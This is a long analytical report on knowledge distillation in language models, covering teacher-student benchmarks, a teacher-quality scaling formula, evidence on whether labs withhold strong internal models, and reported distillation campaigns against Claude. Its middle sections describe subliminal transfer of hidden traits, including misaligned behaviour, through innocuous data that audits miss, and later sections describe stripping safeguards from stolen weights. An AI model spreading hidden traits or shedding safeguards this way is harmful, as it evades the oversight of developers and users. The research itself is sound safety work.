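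DeepSeek also tested whether a small model needs a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, and compared the result with a model of the same size that had only learned from R1's text. The table gives their scores as percentages, along with those of R1 and the smallest distilled model.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | Distilled, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | Distilled, 1.5 billion |
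|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 28.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 16.9 |

On every test, the larger student scored between 87 and 97% of its teacher's score and beat the model trained without a teacher. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its students after distillation, but expected that doing so would improve them substantially. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, and a better reinforcement learning recipe might have narrowed the gap. The result is still strong for a developer that already has the teacher.

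The student needs much less memory than R1 but almost as much computation per token. Each replica of the student holds 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion. However, R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the student uses all of its own.

The smallest student retained some of R1's abilities much better than others. It reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of R1's score on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

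### When a stronger teacher stops helping

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They measured quality by cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(probability) that a model gives to the tokens that really come next in new text, so lower is better. The formula predicted the results to within about 1%:

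L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A ÷ N_S^a + B ÷ D_S^b)^g

L_S is the student's cross-entropy and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the cross-entropy the student would have reached on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

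The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text. The two factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. At first the student improves overall, but beyond a certain point the rise in the second term outweighs the fall in the first, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. The teacher's size has no separate effect in this formula, so a small teacher and a large one with the same cross-entropy produce equally good students.

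Ordinary training catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data or computing, and the amount it needs grows with the student's size. Ordinary training is always the better use of computing if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, but that doesn't apply to a company that already has a strong model for its own staff. Even for that company, a teacher may add little to a small model's basic training, because companies train small commercial models on many trillions of tokens and the experiments stopped at 512 billion. Distillation looks more useful in the later stages of training, where DeepSeek's student learned reasoning skills that it didn't develop as well without a teacher.

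Two studies from 2026 also found that teachers can be too strong. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 different teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student improved its benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, and one with 8 billion parameters improved it by 2.8%. These gains are relative to a score of about 40%, so the difference is roughly half a percentage point. The two teachers were almost level on text unlike the training data, and the larger one was slightly better on text similar to it. Even a teacher smaller than the student and trained on less text could help a little, as long as the student also learned from the real text.

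Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, studied 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. A student with half a billion parameters reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Larger students kept gaining from larger teachers until the teacher was about the student's own size. Whenever a small expert taught a larger model, the student outperformed its teacher, so a developer could do its expensive reinforcement learning on a small model and then use that model to teach a larger one.

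These experiments used models far smaller than those companies now sell, and Bao and colleagues ran each pairing once. The losses from too strong a teacher were also modest, about three points for a teacher 28 times the student's size. Still, the experiments suggest that a company with a huge internal model and a very small product model should try a mid-sized teacher before assuming the strongest one is best.

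### What a good score can hide

A student can match its teacher on the main benchmark and still be much less reliable. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, collects evidence that students can lose the teacher's ability to recognise when it is unsure, handle rare cases, resist adversarial inputs and judge what to refuse. In one study of distilled code models that Wang cites, attacks reduced the students' performance by up to 285% more than their teachers'. Up to 62% of the behaviour tested differed between teacher and student in ways that accuracy scores missed. Both figures are worst cases, and Wang doesn't claim that every student loses all of these abilities.

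Factual recall probably suffers too, though the evidence is indirect. A smaller model can store fewer facts, and Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a distilled student nearly reproduced 502 passages from its training data, compared with 1,104 for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Reproducing passages is different from knowing facts, though, and doing it less is good for privacy. On-policy distillation is also poorly suited to teaching new facts, because the teacher only scores what the student writes, and the student will rarely write a fact it hasn't already seen.

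Long tasks are a weak point because mistakes build up in a student that learned from teacher-written text, and the teacher's marks become less useful late in a long answer. A student that learns only from final answers also never sees the intermediate steps, so *Position* (2026), which argues against using large models for every business task, predicts that such a student will do well on typical inputs and fail on longer or altered ones.

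Some results are encouraging. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students trained by on-policy distillation on short mathematics problems in English also improved on problems in Chinese and on long problems made by chaining several together. When teacher and student came from the same original model, the student approached the teacher's level on both kinds of problem. A teacher from a different original model produced smaller gains, even when its own scores were higher.

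### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn things from its teacher that nobody meant to teach. Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from pictures of other digits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

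The experimenters tell a teacher model, for example, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a student model on those answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. It quite often names the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

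Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times per question. In their strongest result with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), a teacher with a preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without the system prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

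They also found that the effect depends on LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. This is the best reason to doubt that subliminal learning matters much when developers make commercial models, since they may well train all the weights on far more varied data.

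But other studies have found it in data that looks more like what developers use. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher that loved a particular animal to paraphrase ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. They note that earlier experiments had passed on misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight new kinds of training task tested, with large differences between traits. In the summarising task, a love of whales transferred almost completely and a love of giraffes not at all.

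The teacher may be able to influence the student without writing anything. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model with a hidden preference for one animal purely as a judge. The student wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and the judge scored each list. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's. The typical shift was tiny, changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several set-ups the student's answers hardly changed. The students were also very small, at 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. However, Kim and Choi found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could influence what students said.

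No transfer was detected when the judge came from a different model family. Cloud and colleagues also linked the effect to a shared starting point. This creates a tradeoff for developers, because ability also transfers best when the teacher and student come from the same family. Using an unrelated teacher would probably block much of the hidden transfer, but the student might learn less.

### How one fault can reach every served model

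Ordinary faults can pass from teacher to student without a hidden channel. A student that trains on its teacher's text learns the teacher's errors as correct answers. On-policy distillation can penalize a student for a correct answer if the teacher would have got it wrong. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student can inherit a teacher's biases even from unbiased text, because the bias is in the teacher's probabilities.

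A teacher model is most useful when it trains many students. The company can generate one set of text or probabilities, use it to train its large, medium and small products, and then use one of those models to help train the next generation. A fault in the teacher, whether from accident or tampering, can then appear in everything the company sells. Comparing two of the company's models may not reveal the fault, because both learned from the same source. A judge model from the same family may also miss a mistake that it would make itself.

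Reading the training data helps catch visible errors, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that standard auditing of the data would miss a subliminal signal. Examining the model may be more useful. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait in nearly every student they tested, using only the trained student's weights. Those traits were simple preferences the experimenters had planted, so a subtle fault that nobody expects could be much harder to find. Once a company does find a fault, correcting the teacher doesn't fix the students already trained from it. The company has to test each student separately and retrain those that have the fault.

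## Finding out how common the arrangement is

No company publishes a list of the models it has trained and kept internal, so anyone counting them has to combine announcements, leaks and guesses. The resulting count is a minimum, because it would miss any teacher model that a company kept completely secret.

### Sorting the cases and grading the evidence

A useful first step in telling the four arrangements apart is to check who can use a developer's strongest model today. If any paying customer can, that model and any cheaper ones offered with it are a served family. If only approved customers can, the arrangement is restricted access. If nobody outside the company can, the model is either in early internal use or a withheld teacher, and it may take a year to find out which.

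A withheld teacher, an unreleased model used to train smaller ones, is the hardest case to confirm. Outsiders can eventually judge whether a model will be released, but they can rarely tell which models were trained on its output, because training data written by a model leaves no public trace unless the company mentions it.

Each claim about a model also needs a grade. A developer's statement is usually the best evidence, because the developer knows where its models are, though it may have commercial reasons to be vague. The value of a press report depends on how many people spoke to the reporter and what they could see. An outside estimate starts from public figures such as prices or benchmark scores, so other people can repeat the calculation, but some inputs may be guesses. A rumour is a leak or an assertion whose origin nobody can check.

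Two claims about the same model can have different grades. Anthropic says its staff use Model 2 to generate data, which counts as a developer's statement. It is only an inference that this data went into a model now on sale, so Model 2 is a possible withheld teacher for now.

A claim's grade doesn't improve when other outlets repeat it. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models than they sell, and other outlets retold the story within days. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) relies on a media report of interviews with more than twenty insiders, so it retells the story without adding new witnesses.

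### Large models that customers never got, or soon lost

Claude 3.5 Opus is the best-known model alleged to have been withheld and used to train a smaller one. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would release the model later that year, then removed the promise from its website. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it performed well. By their account, Anthropic kept the model within the company and used it to write training data and score answers for a new version of the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new Sonnet was much better and cost about the same to serve, which left little reason to sell a more expensive model.

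Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, accepted that Anthropic had trained the model and kept it, but doubted that it was very good. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. Lee argued that a company with a dramatically better model would sell it at whatever price made it profitable. Customers would evidently pay, since OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for the most powerful version of its o1 model. Lee also noted that the two accounts are compatible, because a model can be a disappointing product and still be useful for training smaller models.

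In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied at least part of the story, writing in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. His denial may not cover the October update that SemiAnalysis was writing about, because he said the training took place nine to twelve months before the essay, which better fits the first 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The evidence for the 3.5 Opus story is a press report that Anthropic has disputed, though people often cite the story as proof that companies hide their best models to teach smaller ones.

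Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a better example. Meta announced the model in April 2025, while it was still in training, and said it had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta said it had already used Behemoth as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model whose weights anyone could download. That July, The New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because of poor results in internal tests, and that its teams had stopped running new tests on it. Meta appears never to have released it.

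Meta's own statement establishes that Behemoth was a teacher, and Meta withheld it. Meta had announced the model, published its size and planned to release it, but held it back after finding that it wasn't good enough, not to keep it secret. The episode supports Lee's view of why large models stayed inside companies at the time.

OpenAI's Orion supports it too, because OpenAI did sell that model. Lee reads the SemiAnalysis article as hinting that OpenAI was using Orion to write data for smaller models and judge their answers instead of releasing it. In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 for $150 per million output tokens, ten times the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April it launched GPT-4.1 at $8 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July, because the newer model did as well or better on many tasks for far less money.

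OpenAI had reportedly meant to keep GPT-4.5, a very large model, as a teacher for other models, but within months customers could buy it. It was not far enough ahead of its rivals for OpenAI to want to keep serving it at that price. OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5 to train other models before or after withdrawing it, but no public evidence establishes this.

### Families with the large model on sale

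Developers ordinarily sell models in several sizes at once. Google announced its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and the smaller 1.5 Flash in May, and said that it had trained Flash by distillation from Pro. A company that kept its strongest model internal would use the same technique to train the smaller models it serves, but Google also sold access to Pro.

By December 2024, Google had gone a year without releasing a successor to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its biggest model. That gap is poor evidence that Google was using an unreleased Ultra to train its smaller models, because it might have skipped the largest size altogether. Google said that 1.5 Pro already performed at about the level of 1.0 Ultra, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed 1.5 Pro. According to Lee, Bloomberg had also reported that a forthcoming Gemini model was falling short of Google's expectations.

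OpenAI also serves a family of models that includes mini and nano versions, but their names and prices don't show whether OpenAI distilled them from the flagship.

Claude Opus 5 is a good test of how much one can infer from performance. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, it matches Fable 5 on many tasks at half the cost and comes within 0.5% of it on two coding benchmarks. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 an overall score of 61 and Fable 5 a 60. (Fable 5's score includes the requests that its classifiers passed to an older model.) In that test, Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task and Fable 5 cost $2.75. But Opus 5 had less factual knowledge than Fable 5, and on one test of factual knowledge its hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's.

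Distillation would explain well why a cheaper model nearly equals its larger sibling on coding but knows fewer facts, but Anthropic could also have got this result by building a smaller model with better data and a newer recipe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pair of comments on the forum LessWrong, fitted lines to Anthropic's benchmark scores and found the Opus models improving at 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models at 27 to 29. dprkay suggested that Opus was catching up partly because Anthropic could now distil from Mythos, but this is still a guess. However Opus 5 was trained, it serves the commercial purpose of a distilled model, because Anthropic made it the default for Max subscribers and it therefore takes traffic that might otherwise go to Fable 5.

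### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are the main counterexample to the idea that companies keep their best weights on a few guarded machines. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a machine that serves the public version also holds the weights of the restricted one. Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same when the classifiers don't intervene.

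Anthropic's launch announcement describes Fable 5 as available everywhere but doesn't name any cloud platforms. It does confirm that other companies' platforms carry the model, because its 30-day data retention rule covers traffic on "both first- and third-party surfaces". The names come from the cloud companies:

- Amazon: AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 from launch through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. It also described Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers.
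- Google: Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced on 9 June that the model was generally available on Google Cloud.
- Microsoft: Asianet Newsable reported that Microsoft had added Fable 5 to its Foundry platform at the same time.

The evidence for Amazon and Google comes from the sellers themselves, and the evidence for Microsoft is a press report.

Selling Claude through three platforms doesn't necessarily mean there are three sets of copies of the weights, because a platform can forward a customer's request to machines that Anthropic runs somewhere else. The evidence that weights sit in another company's data centres is strongest for Bedrock, because AWS says it keeps customers' data within AWS. At launch, Yun (2026) listed Bedrock regions in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, while Claude Platform on AWS was available in North America, South America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific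 region. The chips aren't always in the region where customers send requests, but it would be hard to serve this many customers from a handful of machines.

Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be very high and hard to predict, so it limited use by including the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. It planned to charge for it separately after that until it had more capacity. A developer can limit the number of replicas this way while selling its best model to anyone willing to pay. Anthropic also temporarily suspended access to both models.

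In the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were again the same model with different safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* (Adorno, 2026). Pro subscribers could buy credits to use Fable 5.1, and Max subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Mythos 5.1 went to scientists and security researchers in a trusted access programme. When AWS (2026) began to offer Fable 5.1 in September, it noted that Anthropic had designated the model a Covered Model, which brings extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever it is sold.

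By August, Anthropic had Model 2, which was noticeably better than Fable 5. But it chose to sell Fable 5, a model from its top tier, through at least three cloud companies, even though it had strong commercial and security reasons to sell only a weaker student model.

### How long companies use a model before they sell it

Early internal use is much easier to document, because most developers do it and some disclose it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes it as normal for the leading companies to use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. They spend that time on safety testing, evaluation and further improvement. One example in the paper is Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

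The general public waited longer than that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and sent it to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot. Fable 5, the first model of that class available to everyone, followed on 9 June. Internal use lasted at least six weeks before restricted access began, so even if the announcement came on 30 April, nearly three months passed between the first internal use and general release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is another case of restricted access.

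Outside testing gives a lower limit on how long other models existed before release. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, so a complete or nearly complete version existed at least two weeks before customers got it.

Even a short head start can give a company a large lead if its new model is much better than the last. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analysed the jump to Mythos Preview. It cites a plausible but unconfirmed leak that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, called Capybara inside the company, that is larger than Opus. If a one-off increase in computing power explains the jump, later models may improve more slowly again. The article also says Anthropic may tune its models to its own benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger than it was. The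 technologist Ramez Naam adjusted the score to match public ones and got a less impressive result, though his adjustment may contain errors.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the most visible products of models that nobody outside the companies can use. Huxiu reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased GPT model on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, which Mills describes as a "research" version. The team behind the Lean proof checker verified the proof.

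These results show that both companies had very capable unreleased models by the autumn, but not how far ahead of the public models they were. To measure that gap, somebody would have to test a released model on the same problems, with the same expert guidance and amount of computing.

Computing could account for much of the difference. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a 36-hour research run that uses 31 million tokens with a customer on a $200 monthly plan, who could use about 3 million in the same time. At list prices the research run would cost about $1,250, which many companies could afford. In a post about internal models, the forecaster Peter Wildeford put the ratio far higher, at something like 10,000 times the computing ordinary users get. No customer can make up that difference by buying a bigger plan, but it comes from the chips a company owns, which someone who stole the weights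 wouldn't get.

It is also too early to tell whether these models are in early internal use or will turn out to be withheld teachers.

### Whether the gap is growing

The size of the gap depends on how fast the company's models improve and how long it uses each one before release:

lead over the public = progress per year × years between internal use and release

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as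 Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

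Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit one big jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) When the unreleased models are included, a lasting acceleration fits better. Anyone who tracks progress only through products on sale could therefore miss a change in pace for some months.

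dprkay used the same graph to estimate the gap itself. Two internal models, which METR labels Model 2 and Model 3 Early, appear at the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the current rate of about 29 points a year, that is roughly three weeks of progress. dprkay takes the matching dates to mean that each internal model and its public counterpart are versions of the same pre-trained model. If so, the public version already contains the most expensive part of the training, and the company is keeping only some later improvements to itself.

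This is an outside estimate from a few points on a chart, but it agrees with Anthropic's description of Model 2 as a smaller step beyond Mythos 5 than Mythos was beyond Opus 4.6.

The same figures show roughly how much speed and delay each contribute. If the rate is now 29 points a year, it was about 15 a year before the acceleration.

| Time between internal use and release | Lead at the old pace | Lead at the current pace |
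|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 6 weeks | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 months | 7.6 points | 14.5 points |

If a company always waits six weeks, doubling the pace nearly doubles its lead. But a company that used to wait six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and now waits six weeks would have a smaller lead than before, even at the doubled pace. METR measured the pace, but no comparable study has measured whether the delays are getting longer, and the known cases are too few and too different to show a trend.

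Delays may get longer from now on. Mills reports that OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic has said it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If either company did, the gap between its internal and public models would grow with every month of progress.

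Mills also gives the most direct evidence that the gap is already large. People familiar with the debates at both companies told Axios that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, but they are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement.

It is hard to reconcile with a lead of three weeks, though both could be right. METR's team left Anthropic on 29 October, and a company can finish a much better model in a month. Mills's sources were also talking about OpenAI, which METR's assessment didn't cover. The benchmarks behind the AECI are increasingly saturated, so two models that get nearly everything right will score about the same even if one is much better at open-ended research. Insiders may also be comparing what they can do with a huge computing budget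 to what customers can do on a subscription.

### Reasons to doubt a large hidden lead

Some doubts concern the measurements. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about double only recently. The error bars are so wide, dprkay adds, that the whole pattern could be noise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models and that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but still thinks the central finding is significant.

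Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the removal, described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and says that the evidence often had several plausible readings. It also took no payment. The assessment is therefore much better than a leak, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment on the central point.

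Lee raises a separate, economic doubt. A company that keeps a much better model inside gives up revenue, and the high margins on serving large models make that loss bigger than it was in 2024. This argument fit Behemoth and Orion well, but it is weaker now because a company may hold back a model it can't control well enough to sell, as Mills's sources describe. In 2024 it was reasonable to guess that an unreleased model was disappointing, but by late 2026 it might equally be too capable to release.

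Outsiders also learn about internal models late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had nearly four months earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had given the evaluators access. Outsiders can say very little about the size of the lead at developers that haven't.

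### The cases side by side

| Case | Arrangement | Grade of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus (2024) | Possible withheld teacher | Press report, disputed by the developer |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Withheld teacher, after a planned release failed | Developer's statement that it was a teacher; press report on its fate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Served for about five months, then withdrawn from the programming interface | Developer's statement |
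| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash (2024) | Served family, with distillation | Developer's statement |
| OpenAI's mini and nano models | Served family; distillation not established | Developer's statement that they are smaller variants |
| Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 (2026) | Served family; distillation not established | Developer's statement that both are on sale; a guess about the training |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Same weights, with general access to one version and restricted access to the other | Statements by the developer and cloud companies |
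| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Early internal use for at least six weeks, then restricted access | Policy researchers' report; press report on the number of recipients |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Restricted access, described as temporary | Press report of the developer's statement |
| Model 2 (2026) | Internal model, possible withheld teacher | Developer's statement that it exists; outside estimate of its lead |
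| Models behind the autumn 2026 mathematics | Internal models, too recent to classify | Press reports; announcement by an Anthropic employee |

Served families are the norm, and the evidence for them is the strongest because customers can buy the models. Early internal use is nearly as certain and probably almost universal among the leading developers, usually starting weeks to a few months before release. Restricted access is well documented at two companies in 2026, but both presented it largely as a step toward wider release.

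There are few public examples of a company training smaller models on a stronger model that it withheld. Of the models discussed here, Behemoth is the only one whose developer confirmed this use, and Meta withheld it because its performance was disappointing. Claude 3.5 Opus and Model 2 are possible cases. There may well be others, since a company can train on an internal model's output without telling anyone, but the claim that this is standard practice is an inference.

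Anthropic and OpenAI very likely both have stronger models than they sell. The measured lead of Anthropic's internal models over the ones it sold was modest in the summer and autumn of 2026. Progress has sped up, so the same delay before release probably now produces a larger gap in capability. It is unclear whether Anthropic's gap has become as large as Mills's sources believe, and no one has published even a rough measurement for OpenAI.

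## What the served model still gives away

An adversary can still gain a lot from the student when the teacher stays inside the company. A thief can copy the student's weights. Another company can query the student and train its own model on the answers without breaking into anything. This is called outside distillation, and developers reported in 2026 that it was happening on a very large scale.

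### What a thief gets with the student's weights

A thief who has the student's weights can train away its refusals. Safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers that screened requests to Fable 5, take no work to remove because the thief wouldn't run them. Nobody can close the thief's account or limit how many questions the thief asks. The thief can also read the student's probabilities for any text and use them to train other models.

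But anyone can already download a strong open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a stolen student is worth only what it adds beyond the best of those models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, gives a rough idea of the difference.

| Model | Released (2026) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models | 19 May | 156.3 |
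| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 156.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March | 148.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, open weights | 27 January | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6, open weights | 20 April | 151.6 |

A thief who stole GPT-5.4 mini in March would have had a model that scored half a point higher than Kimi K2.5, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Five weeks later, Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have been much more valuable to steal. It scored almost as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.7 points higher than Kimi K2.6. That lead is more than half the average gap between the best closed and open models in those months.

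If a developer sells only a small model, a thief who steals it may get almost nothing of value or something close to the frontier, depending on how good it is. A small model also needs fewer chips to run, which probably helps a criminal group more than a government.

### Why answers teach less than probabilities

An outsider who can only ask questions gets a weaker signal than the developer does. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, gives the example of a teacher model that classifies a picture and assigns a probability of 85% to a motorcycle, 12% to an e-bike, 2.7% to a donkey and 0.3% to less plausible answers. The developer can read all four numbers, but a customer sees only the word "motorcycle".

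Suppose the customer asks the same question repeatedly, and the model picks its answer at random in those proportions. Estimating the 12% with a typical error of a tenth of its value would take about 730 tries, and estimating the 0.3% equally well would take about 33,000. A language model produces a set of probabilities like this for every token it writes, so nobody could recover them all by asking.

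Long answers make up for much of this. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from R1's text alone, and the 32-billion-parameter one still reached 87 to 97% of R1's scores. A worked solution shows the steps as well as the result, so copiers want the model's reasoning too.

Outsiders can also use a served model as a judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. An outsider can therefore get text and judgments, but not the teacher's probabilities or its score for each token the student writes.

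If the served model is a student, an outsider who trains a copy on its answers learns from the teacher only indirectly. If the student keeps 90% of the teacher's score on some test and the copy keeps 90% of the student's, the copy ends up with 81% of the teacher's score. Real losses are less regular, but an outsider can't get facts or skills from the student that it never learned, however many questions they ask.

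A copy can outscore the student it was trained on, because the copier can add its own reinforcement learning or combine answers from several companies' models. Serving only the student also protects the teacher less as the student improves. A student that does 97% as well as its teacher on a test exposes nearly all of the teacher's ability that the test measures. The company wants its product to be as good as possible, so its commercial interest works against secrecy here.

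Withholding the teacher doesn't protect it if the company serves the same weights under another name. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so anyone who collects Fable 5's answers is getting them directly from the Mythos 5 weights.

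A copy trained on a model's answers doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that such a copy can help with dangerous biology work or cyberattacks even if the collected answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning ability carries over.

### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation of their models by outsiders in February. Lawfare notes that Google cited one attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

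Anthropic has published the most detail. It doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the companies it accuses went through resellers that run large numbers of fraudulent accounts. The table combines its February and September statements with its June letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes. An exchange is one request and its answer.

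| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
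| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
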